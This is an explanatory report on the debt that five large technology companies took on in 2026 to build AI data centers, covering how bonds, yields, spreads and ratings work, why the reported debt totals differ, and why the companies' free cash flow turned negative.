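# Big Tech's Debt for AI Data Centers in 2026

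## What was reported in July 2026 and how corporate bonds work

Five American technology companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars, largely to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). They are Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta Platforms (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft and Oracle. They borrow mainly by selling bonds, which are loans divided into small tradable pieces, to pension funds, insurance companies and other investors. In the week of July 6 to 10, 2026, news reports covered both the size of this borrowing and some resistance to it.

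On Tuesday, July 7, Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds and met weak demand. *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Bank of America judged it the poorest showing for a hyperscaler's new bonds since a Meta sale in October 2025, although investors still ordered more bonds than Amazon was selling. A hyperscaler is a company that builds and runs very large data centers, and here the word means the five companies above.

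On July 9, S&P Global Ratings, one of the three big agencies that grade borrowers, lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest grade above "junk". S&P tied the cut to the scale of Oracle's spending on AI, according to the trade site PPC Land.

On Friday, July 10, Bloomberg reported that the five companies had doubled their debt. They had added about $350 billion over five years, according to PYMNTS's summary of Bloomberg's data in *Big Tech Doubles Down on AI Infrastructure*. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold about $194 billion of bonds in 2026 through July 7, according to a Reuters analysis (Murugaboopathy, 2026). The $350 billion is growth in total debt and the $194 billion is new bonds sold, so adding them would probably count some borrowing twice.

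Amazon's sale is probably the better indicator for the group. Oracle's finances look very different from those of the other four, so a downgrade of Oracle may not mean much for Microsoft. Amazon is a large, profitable borrower with a high credit rating, and it still had to offer extra interest to complete the sale.

### The companies and what they are building

Hyperscalers run the data centers where AI models are trained and used, as Tracy described them for Reuters in March 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle also rent out computing power to other businesses, which is called cloud computing. Meta has built its data centers mostly for its own services.

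Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) distinguishes Oracle from the other four companies, which have long been profitable and generated a lot of cash. Oracle spent decades selling databases and business software. According to PPC Land, renting out computing infrastructure brought in 27% of Oracle's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, and S&P expects that share to reach almost 60% two years later.

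The other companies are changing too, though less abruptly. Once a company has written a program, another copy costs next to nothing, so a software business earns high margins without spending much on buildings or machines. Cloud computing already required warehouses full of servers, and AI has raised spending much faster. Business Report's *Tech giants are piling on debt to fund AI expansion* puts the five companies' expected 2026 spending at up to $725 billion, most of it for data centers and the chips inside them.

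An AI data center is a large industrial building, or a campus of them, with a high-capacity electricity supply. It houses racks of servers with specialized chips that do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Fast network links connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job, and cooling equipment removes the heat.

Owners have to pay for nearly all of this before it earns any money, because they sell computing time, or services that run on it, and can't provide either until the power is on and the chips are in place. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in April 2026 that the company's cloud business has to pay cash for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear six months to two years before it can profit from them. According to Gerut, Jassy added that faster growth means more of this spending in the short term.

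Fast growth can make a company spend more than it takes in, even though growth usually brings in money, because the company pays for new sites before they earn anything. Suppose a company spends $10 billion this year on sites that will open next year and return $3 billion annually. If it spends $20 billion next year on a second batch, it will pay out $17 billion more than it takes in from the first, even if every site performs as planned. The gap closes only when spending stops growing so quickly or when enough older sites are earning money to cover the cost of new ones.

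By contrast, Oracle buys the equipment but leases the land, buildings and power, and pays no rent until the landlord delivers a finished site, according to its principal financial officer, Doug Kehring (Fortune, 2025). Someone else therefore pays for construction. Once the site is delivered, Oracle owes rent even if it has fewer customers than it hoped.

A company can fund an investment that hasn't yet earned money by using its savings and current income, selling new shares, or borrowing. Bonds are the main form of borrowing here.

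### What a bond promises

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *What Are Corporate Bonds?* describes a bond as a debt obligation, like an IOU. The investor lends money to the company, which is legally required to repay it with interest. The amount the company must repay is the principal, or face value. The coupon is the yearly interest, stated as a percentage of the principal, and the maturity is the date the principal is due.

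A company that sells a $1,000 bond with a 5% coupon and a maturity of ten years receives $1,000 today, pays the holder $50 a year for ten years, and then returns the $1,000. (American companies usually pay half the coupon every six months, which changes the arithmetic only slightly.) Maturities vary widely. Amazon's July bonds ran from three to 40 years, and in February 2026 Alphabet sold a 100-year bond.

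The bondholder gets only those payments, however much the data centers earn for shareholders, and may not get the principal back if the data centers fail badly enough. Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* quotes Brad Briner, the state treasurer of North Carolina, whose office oversees retirement money for public employees, on Oracle's bets: "We get the downside risks but don't get as much upside." Because bond investors don't share in the growth, they have to be paid for risk through interest, so they tend to argue over fractions of a percentage point.

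### Why the price falls when the yield rises

The coupon is fixed after the sale, but the bond's price can change as investors trade it. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the price they paid, assuming they hold the bond to maturity and the company makes every payment. Someone who pays $1,000 for the bond above earns a yield of 5%.

Now suppose that, soon after the sale, buyers demand 5.5% to lend to this company for ten years. A new $1,000 bond would have to pay $55 a year. Nobody will pay $1,000 for the old bond, which pays $50 a year, so its price has to fall until its return is 5.5%.

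To find that price, ask how much money, invested today at 5.5%, would grow into each of the promised payments. The $50 due in one year is worth $50 ÷ 1.055, or $47.39. The $50 due in two years is worth $50 ÷ 1.055², or $44.92, and so on down the line:

Price = 50/1.055 + 50/1.055² + … + 50/1.055¹⁰ + 1,000/1.055¹⁰

The ten coupons have a present value of $376.88 and the final $1,000 has a present value of $585.43, so the bond's price is $962.31. The yield's rise of half a percentage point has lowered the price by almost 4%.

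The buyer who pays $962.31 gets the extra return in two ways. The yearly $50 is about 5.2% of the purchase price, a figure that the broker Charles Schwab and others call the current yield. The buyer also gains $37.69 when the company repays the full $1,000. "Yield" on its own normally means the whole return, which is 5.5% here.

Longer bonds fall further, because the holder is stuck with the inferior coupon for more years. The same half-point rise gives these prices for a $1,000 bond with a 5% coupon:

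| Years to maturity | Price at a 5.5% yield |
|---|---|
| 3 | $986.51 |
| 10 | $962.31 |
| 30 | $927.33 |
| 100 | $909.52 |

A larger rise in yields lowers a bond's price more. In the SEC's example, a $1,000 bond with a 3% coupon and nine years left falls to $925 when market rates rise from 3% to 4%.

None of this changes what the company owes on the old bond. It still pays $50 a year, and an investor who keeps the bond until it matures receives everything promised. An investor who has to sell early takes the loss. The company pays more interest when it next borrows. On a new $25 billion bond sale, an extra half percentage point adds $125 million a year in interest.

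### Spreads, ratings and the two markets

A corporate bond's yield can rise because interest rates have risen generally or because investors want more for lending to that company. Traders tell these causes apart using the spread, the extra yield the bond pays over a government bond of similar maturity. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

If the ten-year government bond yields 4.3% and the company's bond yields 5%, the spread is 70 basis points. If the yields rise to 4.8% and 5.5%, the spread is still 70 basis points, and the rise gives no information about the company. If only the company's yield rises to 5.5%, the spread widens to 120 basis points. The bond's price is $962.31 in both cases, but only the wider spread suggests that investors have become less willing to hold the company's debt.

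Spreads on hyperscaler bonds are modest by this standard, and they increase with maturity. According to Murugaboopathy's figures, the median spread for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in 2026 was 40 basis points on bonds of two to four years and 118 basis points on bonds of more than 20 years.

Credit ratings measure the same risk but change more slowly. S&P, Moody's and Fitch grade companies by how likely they are to pay what they owe. A rating of BBB- or better from S&P or Fitch, or Baa3 or better from Moody's, counts as investment grade. Anything lower is high yield, or junk. Junk bonds generally pay more because they carry a greater risk of default, according to the SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?*. The boundary matters because many funds limit or forbid junk bonds. Oracle is now on the bottom edge of investment grade at S&P, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.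 The other four companies have ratings near the top of the scale.

Traders can react to trouble well before a rating agency changes a grade. In July 2025, S&P gave Oracle's rating a negative outlook, a warning of a possible cut, but it kept the rating unchanged for another year. Meanwhile, Oracle's spread widened by 48 basis points between September 1 and November 14, 2025, according to a Bank of America note quoted in *Big 5 AI ‘hyperscalers’ have quadrupled their use of debt* (Edwards, 2025).

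Those price changes took place in the secondary market, where investors trade existing bonds and the company receives nothing. In the primary market, the company sells new bonds through banks and collects the cash, as Amazon did on July 7. The two markets are closely linked because a fund manager considering a new Amazon bond can usually buy an old one instead. If the old one yields 5.5%, a new bond of similar maturity that yields 5.3% will attract few buyers.

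### Borrowing from 2020 to 2025

Excluding leases, the five companies as a group still held more cash than debt at the end of 2025, according to *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’* (Gerut, 2026). They issued an average of about $28 billion of debt a year from 2020 to 2024, and $121 billion in 2025 as of mid-November, according to a Bank of America count in Edwards. The 2025 figure includes $27 billion for a single Meta data center in Louisiana.

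The companies sold $40 billion of bonds in 2020, well above the five-year average. Sales rose far more in 2025, and much of the increase came late in the year, when Alphabet, Oracle and Meta sold more than $70 billion within weeks. By Gerut's figures, Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion in twelve months, but its balance sheet did not look weak because it held $126.8 billion in cash.

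Forecasters underestimated how much more the companies would borrow. In November 2025, the Bank of America analyst Yuri Seliger, whose note supplied the $121 billion count, expected about $100 billion more in borrowing in 2026. By the first week of July, four of the five companies had sold nearly twice that amount in bonds.

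## What the $350 billion counts, and why other totals differ

News outlets took two different totals from Bloomberg's July 10 report. PYMNTS and Business Report wrote that the five companies had added about $350 billion to their debt. If that doubled the debt, they owed about $350 billion five years ago and about $700 billion in July. The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn* said the companies "have doubled their debt to $350bn", which would mean they started with about $175 billion.

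Bloomberg almost certainly meant that the companies added $350 billion of debt. Sina Finance's *AI投资狂潮之下 科技巨头债务规模翻倍* (2026), a Chinese account from the same day, also describes the $350 billion as newly added debt. The "to" in the opening of The Next Web's article looks like a slip, because the article later describes the companies as "piling on" that amount. The summaries also differ on the starting date, with Techstrong IT dating the increase from 2019 and the others referring only to the past five years.

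### What the companies owed in mid-2026

The companies publish what they owe every quarter, so both readings can be tested. The table below draws on Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the SEC, on second-quarter results from Amazon and Meta (2026), and on Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026). Oracle's figure comes from Zacks, an investment research firm. "Debt" here means bonds and loans. Lease liabilities are the rent a company has committed to pay on buildings and equipment it already uses.

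| Company | Date in 2026 | Debt | Lease liabilities on a separate line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | June 30 | $100.2 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Amazon | June 30 | $128.9 billion | $94.3 billion |
| Meta | June 30 | $83.7 billion | $28.7 billion |
| Microsoft | June 30 | $40.3 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Oracle | May 31 | $129.5 billion | no figure |
| Total | | about $483 billion | about $154 billion |

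(Amazon's debt figure leaves out bonds due within a year, so the true total is slightly higher.)

The $483 billion of bonds and loans fits neither reading, since it is far above $350 billion and far below $700 billion. Timing explains part of the mismatch, because the June 30 accounts came out after Bloomberg's report. At the end of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together owed about $173 billion. Adding Microsoft, and Oracle at its May 2026 level, brings the total to roughly $345 billion. The reading "to $350 billion" would therefore have been about right for bonds and loans at the start of the year, but it was badly out of date by July.

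Leases probably explain the rest. Adding the last column of the table brings the total to about $637 billion, which still leaves out Oracle's leases and some of Microsoft's. Microsoft reports its finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit, under other liabilities. They covered about $44 billion of property in mid-2025. With those included, a total near $700 billion looks reasonable.

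The claim that debt doubled also makes more sense if the $350 billion includes leases. If it were all bonds and loans, the five companies would have started with only about $133 billion of debt, which would have more than tripled.

The Next Web and Techstrong IT both put Oracle's debt at about 2.5 times its sales, a figure that seems to count leases, or something like them, as debt. Oracle (2026) reported sales of $67.4 billion for the year that ended in May, and 2.5 times that is $168 billion, well above the $129.5 billion it owed on bonds and loans. Even with the previous year's sales of $57.4 billion, the ratio would be only about 2.3.

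This evidence doesn't prove how Bloomberg calculated its total. Most likely, Bloomberg included leases and the companies owed more than $600 billion by midyear on that basis. "Doubled" and "added $350 billion" can then both be roughly true, since debt that grows from $300 billion to $650 billion has slightly more than doubled. The increase also depends on the starting year. Stock Analysis on Net puts Amazon's debt and finance leases at $51.7 billion at the end of 2019 and $61.4 billion at the end of 2020, so measuring from the later date would reduce the increase by almost $10 billion for Amazon alone.

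The accounts also show that much of the borrowing is recent. Alphabet's debt rose from $48.5 billion to $100.2 billion in the first six months of 2026, and Amazon's long-term debt nearly doubled, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. Meta added $24.9 billion, all of it in the second quarter. Microsoft, by contrast, repaid $3 billion in the year to June and took on no new debt, so its bond debt is shrinking, even though headlines about the five companies' borrowing include it.

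### Debt owed and debt sold

The $483 billion is the amount owed on a particular date, while the $194 billion that Reuters counted is the amount of bonds sold over a period. New bonds add to the amount owed, and repayments reduce it.

Gross issuance counts everything a company borrows, while net issuance subtracts what it repays. In the first half of 2026, Amazon raised $67.0 billion of long-term debt and repaid $2.8 billion. It also raised $15.4 billion from short-term debt and similar items, and repaid $15.7 billion. Its gross borrowing was therefore about $82 billion and its net borrowing about $64 billion. The net figure is close to the $63 billion rise in its long-term debt.

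Nearly all the totals in the news are gross, meaning they don't subtract repayments. This makes little difference for bonds in 2026, because the companies have sold far more than they have repaid. Alphabet raised $56.2 billion in the first half and repaid $5.3 billion. The gap grows over longer periods, so adding up several years of Amazon's bond sales would overstate how much its debt had grown. Amazon sold $18.5 billion of bonds in 2021 and owed $15 billion on them at the end of 2025, according to its list of debts on edgar.tools, a site that republishes filings. It still owed $12 billion of the $17 billion it sold in 2017.

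### Two routes to $194 billion

The $194 billion in Murugaboopathy's Reuters analysis comes from LSEG, a financial data company. It is 79% more than the roughly $108 billion of debt that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold in all of 2025.

Bank of America also put hyperscalers' bonds at $194 billion, out of an estimated $270 billion in AI-related bonds, which leaves $76 billion for other issuers. It reached that figure by dividing up a wider market, while Reuters added up the bonds of four named companies. Leaving out Microsoft made little difference to Reuters' count because Microsoft had sold no bonds.

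A separate count supports the Reuters figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (2026) reported data from Dealogic, another financial data company, showing that all five companies together sold $159 billion of bonds through May. Amazon's July 7 sale brings that to $184 billion. The remaining $10 billion of the Reuters figure would have to come from June, when Amazon also sold bonds in Canadian dollars.

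Sources disagree more about the 2025 baseline. Dealogic and LSEG both count about $108 billion, but Bank of America had already counted $121 billion by mid-November, and Fortune (2026) later gave that as the total for the whole year. The totals probably differ because Bank of America included the $27 billion for Meta's Louisiana data center and the other two did not. Without it, Bank of America's count falls to $94 billion. Adding the $15 billion of bonds that Amazon sold in November, probably too late for that count, gives $109 billion.

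The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that technology companies issued $108.7 billion of bonds in the last three months of 2025, according to Moody's Analytics. That total is nearly the same as Dealogic's, but it covers the whole technology industry for a single quarter.

### Which dollars paid for AI

Anyone counting "AI debt" has to decide which borrowing to include, and the companies' stated purposes don't help much. Amazon planned to use the money from its July bonds for "general corporate purposes", which could include debt repayment, acquisitions and capital expenditure, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Amazon gave the same purpose for the $15 billion of bonds it sold in November 2025.

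This isn't necessarily evasive, because money from bonds goes into the same accounts as money from customers, and after that nobody can say which dollar bought which server. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's business brought in $84.9 billion of cash, and the company spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment. The business could therefore have paid for all the data centers, with the new debt going into savings or toward Wiz, a cloud-security company that Alphabet bought for $29.5 billion in March. The accounts are equally consistent with the business having paid for Wiz and the bonds for data centers.

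Amazon's accounts are a little more informative, because it spent $27 billion more on property and equipment than its business brought in. It also spent $39.8 billion, net of cash acquired, on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. Together, these amounts almost exactly match the $67 billion of long-term debt it raised. But the property and equipment spending includes warehouses for Amazon's shopping business as well as data centers.

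AI is probably the main reason the companies borrowed this much, since the rise in borrowing closely follows the rise in data center spending. But a precise dollar figure for AI debt depends on someone's judgment about which companies and bonds to count. Loans for a single project, like Meta's in Louisiana, are the exception, because the lenders know what they are paying for.

### Wider counts

The largest totals cover many more borrowers. Bloomberg's count of AI-linked debt sales worldwide reached about $335 billion with Amazon's July sale, according to Transport Topics. Including chipmakers and other companies can raise such a total substantially. Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in June, so counting both adds $50 billion.

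The US Federal Reserve's count of debt related to advanced computing is larger still. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported that it had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion for all of 2023. The count includes public bond sales and securities sold under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade bonds that the issuer hasn't registered for sale to the public. It is still incomplete because it leaves out private placements under Section 4(a)(2), another exemption from registration.

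| Who compiled it | Amount | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealogic, in 24/7 Wall St. | $159 billion | Bonds from all five companies | January to May 2026 |
| Reuters, from LSEG data | $194 billion | Bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | January 1 to July 7 |
| S&P Global, in Axios | $255 billion | Bonds and new shares from all five companies | 2026 to about June 10 |
| Bloomberg, in Transport Topics | $335 billion | AI-linked debt from borrowers worldwide | 2026 to July 7 |
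| Sage Advisory, in Murugaboopathy | over $360 billion | Hyperscalers' unpaid debt in US dollars | Amount owed in July |
| Goldman Sachs | $489 billion | New AI-related debt | 2026 to August |
| Unnamed market estimate, in EconoTimes | $599 billion | New AI-related debt | 2026 to late November |
| Federal Reserve, in EconoTimes | over $680 billion | Debt related to advanced computing, public and Rule 144A | 2026 to October |

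Sage Advisory, an investment firm, estimated that the hyperscalers' dollar debt had more than doubled since September 2025, to over $360 billion. This figure is the easiest to misread as support for "doubled to $350 billion", which describes growth over five years. Sage's figure also leaves out debt in other currencies, which made up about 45% of what Alphabet owed in June.

S&P's figure looks too high next to Dealogic's mainly because it includes share sales. Alphabet alone raised almost $50 billion from common and preferred stock in the second quarter.

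Three organizations produced the totals of $335 billion in July, $489 billion in August and $680 billion in October, and each used a different definition. AI borrowing kept growing, but the differences between these totals don't measure that growth. For example, the $599 billion estimate is more recent than the Fed's $680 billion but about $80 billion lower.

EconoTimes cited an estimate of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies' bond sales in 2026, compared with $570 billion to $680 billion for AI-related debt including high-yield bonds. On those figures, the five companies account for roughly a third to half of the new debt. Investment-grade AI bonds from all borrowers came to about $368 billion, so much of the other borrowers' debt came from companies with weaker credit.

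Other sources give even larger totals because they measure different things. TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) gives a total of roughly $3 trillion, which includes $1.65 trillion outside reported debt. The Next Web's $7 trillion is a forecast for the AI debt market in 2029.

### The full year and 2027

In March, Fortune reported that Wall Street estimates of AI-related bond sales in 2026 ranged from $100 billion to $300 billion. By July 7, AI-linked borrowers had passed $300 billion on Bloomberg's count, which may be somewhat broader.

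Goldman Sachs expected the five hyperscalers alone to sell about $250 billion of debt in 2026, according to Murugaboopathy. They had already sold $194 billion by early July, so the forecast implied a much slower second half. A slowdown was plausible because Oracle had announced in June that it didn't plan to issue any more debt in calendar 2026, and people with knowledge of Amazon's July sale told Bloomberg that the sale completed the company's planned dollar borrowing for the year.

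The late-November range of $228 billion to $296 billion is consistent with Goldman's forecast, although it is surprisingly wide for a year that was nearly over. Companies were still borrowing for data centers, and Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* that four of them raised $50 billion and another €15 billion between October 29 and November 5.

Goldman expected the five companies to sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027, 60% more than its forecast for 2026. It also expected debt to equal around 35% of their capital expenditure that year, up from about a third in 2026. Those forecasts imply capital expenditure of more than $1.1 trillion in 2027, compared with about $750 billion in 2026. Most of the expected increase in borrowing therefore comes from higher spending, not from borrowing a larger share of it.

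## Why profitable companies need to borrow

A company can earn a large profit and still run short of cash, because accountants don't deduct most of what it pays for buildings and machines from that year's profit. They spread the cost of a server over the years the company expects to use it, which is called depreciation. In the September quarter of 2026, Alphabet deducted $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment from its profit but paid $51.4 billion for new property and equipment, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

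Profit can also include gains that bring in no money. Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, including $53.4 billion of pre-tax income that came mostly from its investments in Anthropic, an AI developer. An increase in the value of Amazon's stake doesn't give it cash to buy servers unless it sells some of that stake.

Bond investors therefore watch cash more closely than profit:

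Operating cash flow − capital expenditure = free cash flow

Free cash flow is operating cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in, minus capital expenditure (capex), its spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to use its savings or sell bonds or new shares. It can also stop buying back its own shares, which doesn't bring in cash but keeps the shortfall from widening.

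Goldman Sachs expected the five companies to generate about $778 billion of operating cash flow in 2026 and spend $750 billion on capex, according to Murugaboopathy. That would leave about $28 billion. Goldman also expected them to take on $250 billion in new debt, equal to a third of capex, which looks odd because their operating cash flow would already cover the spending.

One explanation is that the total combines five companies, and Microsoft's spare cash doesn't fund Amazon's construction. Free cash flow also doesn't subtract spending on acquisitions, stakes in other companies, dividends, buybacks or debt repayments. And companies often borrow before they need the money.

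The $28 billion had probably disappeared by the fall. In June, Goldman's analysts noted that Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 capex was $770 billion, or 100% of operating cash flow, according to Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026). By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $735 billion, not counting Oracle's spending.

### Amazon's shrinking free cash flow

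Amazon's operations generated $148.5 billion in cash in the twelve months to March 2026, according to its first-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). The company spent $151.0 billion on property and equipment and got $3.7 billion back from equipment sales and incentives. That left free cash flow of $1.2 billion, down from $25.9 billion a year earlier. Operating cash flow grew by $34.6 billion, or 30%, but net spending on property and equipment grew by $59.3 billion.

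The next table adds year-end figures from Amazon and third-quarter results from Amazon (2026) to the comparison. Capex here is net of equipment sales and incentives.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Net capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.9 billion | $77.7 billion | $38.2 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
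| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's shortfall comes entirely from its spending, which nearly tripled in less than two years. Its operating cash flow rose in every row.

The March figure also made Amazon's position look a little better than it was. Over those twelve months, the property and equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for grew by $17.0 billion. If it had paid those bills on delivery, free cash flow would have been about −$16 billion.

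Amazon raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter of 2026, before it needed all the money. Its free cash flow that quarter was about −$17 billion, and it spent another $15 billion on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. It put a net of nearly $6 billion into marketable securities, and its cash balance rose by almost $15 billion, so more than a third of the money was still on hand at the end of March. By the end of June, Amazon's spending for the half-year had caught up with its borrowing, and a week later it sold another $25 billion of bonds.

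(The first quarter is usually a poor one for Amazon's cash, partly because it pays suppliers then for goods it sold over the holidays. Twelve-month figures avoid this problem.)

In February, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on capex in 2026. It raised the plan to $220 billion in July, compared with $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of the total is for AI data centers, but it also includes robots and satellites.

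### How the picture changed after July

When Bloomberg reported on their debt on July 10, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published quarterly accounts only through March. Alphabet's free cash flow for that quarter was about $10 billion, and Amazon's was still just above zero over the twelve months through March. A reader of those accounts could reasonably have concluded that the companies were borrowing mostly by choice.

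AI spending made Alphabet's free cash flow negative in the second quarter of 2026 (Kataria, *Alphabet postQ*, July 27, 2026). It was −$5.9 billion that quarter and −$9.1 billion in the third (Gerut, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Meta's free cash flow fell to −$2.1 billion in the third quarter, from $10.6 billion a year earlier (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026).

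| Company | Latest free cash flow | Period | Planned capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | July to September 2026 | about $200 billion in 2026 |
| Amazon | −$42.4 billion | Twelve months to September 2026 | $220 billion in 2026 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | July to September 2026 | $135–145 billion in 2026 |
| Microsoft | positive (no figure) | July to September 2026 | $175 billion, apparently for the year to June 2027 |
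| Oracle | no figure | | no figure |

Amazon's figure covers a whole year, so it isn't directly comparable with the quarterly ones. Alphabet's free cash flow over the same twelve months was still $19.7 billion, down 73% from a year earlier. The companies also define capex differently. For example, Meta includes principal repayments on finance leases, and Microsoft includes equipment it acquires through such leases.

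Alphabet's third-quarter cash flow may look worse than the underlying trend. Operating income rose 30%, but operating cash flow fell 13%, to $42.3 billion. Rijo attributes the drop mainly to working capital, the money tied up in items such as unsold goods and unpaid customer bills, which absorbed $17.4 billion. Alphabet's inventory has grown from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion, probably because it now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips. Some of that cash should come back when customers pay. If working capital had not absorbed cash, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion.

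But Alphabet's spending is still rising, and its plan for the year implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of 2026. If the business brings in $42.3 billion again, the shortfall will be between $21 billion and $31 billion. Gerut also reports that capex is expected to be $300 billion in 2027, but doesn't name the forecaster.

AI spending may not be the only reason Meta's free cash flow turned negative. The company booked a $9.9 billion charge in the quarter for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, and any part it paid in cash before the end of September also reduced free cash flow.

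Microsoft is the exception. Its free cash flow stayed positive in the September quarter, and its capex rose 30% to $45.2 billion, below the $50.7 billion analysts expected, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Alphabet's capex rose 114% over the same period. Microsoft spent nearly as much as Alphabet, but it had much longer to build up the income to pay for spending on that scale.

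### Why faster growth makes the shortfall worse

Gerut reported that Andy Jassy attributes the shortfall to a delay of six months to two years between paying for capacity and profiting from it.

A simple model shows how much faster growth widens the gap. Suppose each data center returns 30% of its cost in cash every year, starting the year after the company pays for it, and never wears out. The company's spending grows at a steady annual rate, g. If it spends S this year, its spending in all earlier years adds up to

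S/(1+g) + S/(1+g)² + S/(1+g)³ + … = S/g

If spending grows at a rate g each year and the older sites return 30% of their cost each year, they cover 0.30/g of this year's spending. They cover all of it only if spending grows by 30% a year or less. If the first cash arrives after two years instead of one, the share falls to 0.30/(g × (1+g)).

| Yearly growth in spending | Share covered after a one-year wait | Share covered after a two-year wait |
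|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150% | 125% |
| 30% | 100% | 77% |
| 72% | 42% | 24% |
| 100% | 30% | 15% |

The 72% row matches Amazon's planned increase in capex from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026. Alphabet has been close to the bottom row, as its quarterly capex roughly doubled from a year earlier in each of the last four quarters.

The 30% return is invented, and real chips wear out, so the table is not an estimate for either company. Both also have older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, that help cover the shortfall. But every site in the model earns back its cost in a little over three years, so even good investments can leave a shortfall this large.

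So Jassy's explanation is sound, but free cash flow alone can't show whether a company is building far too much. Such a company would report the same kind of shortfall, because it spends the cash before anyone knows whether customers will rent all the capacity.

Sales are better evidence, and so far they support Jassy. Revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, rose 39.3% to $46.0 billion in the September quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years. AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Jassy said customers were using new chips almost as fast as Amazon installed them, according to D'Innocenzio. It is less clear whether revenue will grow enough to repay the whole investment.

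Amazon projects that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Jassy says such growth requires a lot more spending up front, so the shortfall could easily last for years. Investors seemed to be thinking about this in October, when Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading despite strong cloud results.

### Why companies with savings still borrow

In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and similar notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Rijo. The $41.1 billion total was more than four times its free cash flow shortfall. Alphabet also had savings it could have used instead, so the shortfall can't be the whole reason for its borrowing.

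Profitable companies borrow partly because interest lowers their tax bills. A company can generally deduct the interest it pays from its taxable profit, but it can't deduct dividends. If it borrows $10 billion at 5%, it pays $500 million of interest a year. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the deduction saves it $105 million, so the loan costs 3.95% after tax. The saving can be smaller or arrive later, because US law limits these deductions and may require a company to spread the deduction for interest on some construction projects over later years.

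Keeping the savings also costs less than the interest bill suggests. If the company leaves its own $10 billion in government bonds that yield 4%, it earns $400 million a year, which offsets most of the $500 million it pays in interest. Having an extra $10 billion available therefore costs about $100 million a year before tax. That seems reasonable for a company that has signed construction contracts and can't be sure how willing investors will be to lend next year.

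Selling new shares dilutes the ownership of existing shareholders. If a company with 1,000 shares sells 100 more, someone who owned 10% of it now owns about 9.1% and receives a smaller share of future profit. If the company sells bonds instead and the data centers turn out to be very profitable, the existing shareholders keep all the gains. An executive who expects large profits from AI therefore has good reason to prefer bonds.

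Companies also try to match the length of a loan to the life of what it pays for. Suppose a $10 billion building earns $1.5 billion a year. A company that borrows the $10 billion for three years will have earned only $4.5 billion from the building when the loan comes due. It will then need a new loan at whatever interest rate investors demand that year. A 20-year bond gives the company time to earn the money and fixes the interest rate.

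This argument works well for land, buildings and power equipment, but not for chips, which are a large part of the spending. Short-lived assets such as processors made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter, compared with half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Cailian Press (财联社). Microsoft hasn't been selling bonds, but the other companies buy much the same equipment. Today's chips will be scrap long before the longest of Amazon's July bonds comes due. A company that borrows for 40 years to buy chips will still owe the money after it has replaced them several times.

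When analysts asked about funding in July, Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, gave a noncommittal answer: "We have a lot of options available to us" (Fi-Desk, *Amazon issues bumper debt offering*, 2026). Amazon does have many options, but they are getting more expensive as the big technology companies use them. *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026) reports that S&P Global wrote that investors were becoming wary of fast-rising debt at companies known for reliable cash flow. But Moody's still described the companies' balance sheets as among the strongest in the corporate world.

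### Share sales and buybacks in 2026

For years, large technology companies used spare cash to buy back their own shares, which gives each remaining share a larger claim on profit. Goldman's analysts noted in June that the hyperscalers had reduced buybacks and turned to selling debt and shares to pay for more capital spending.

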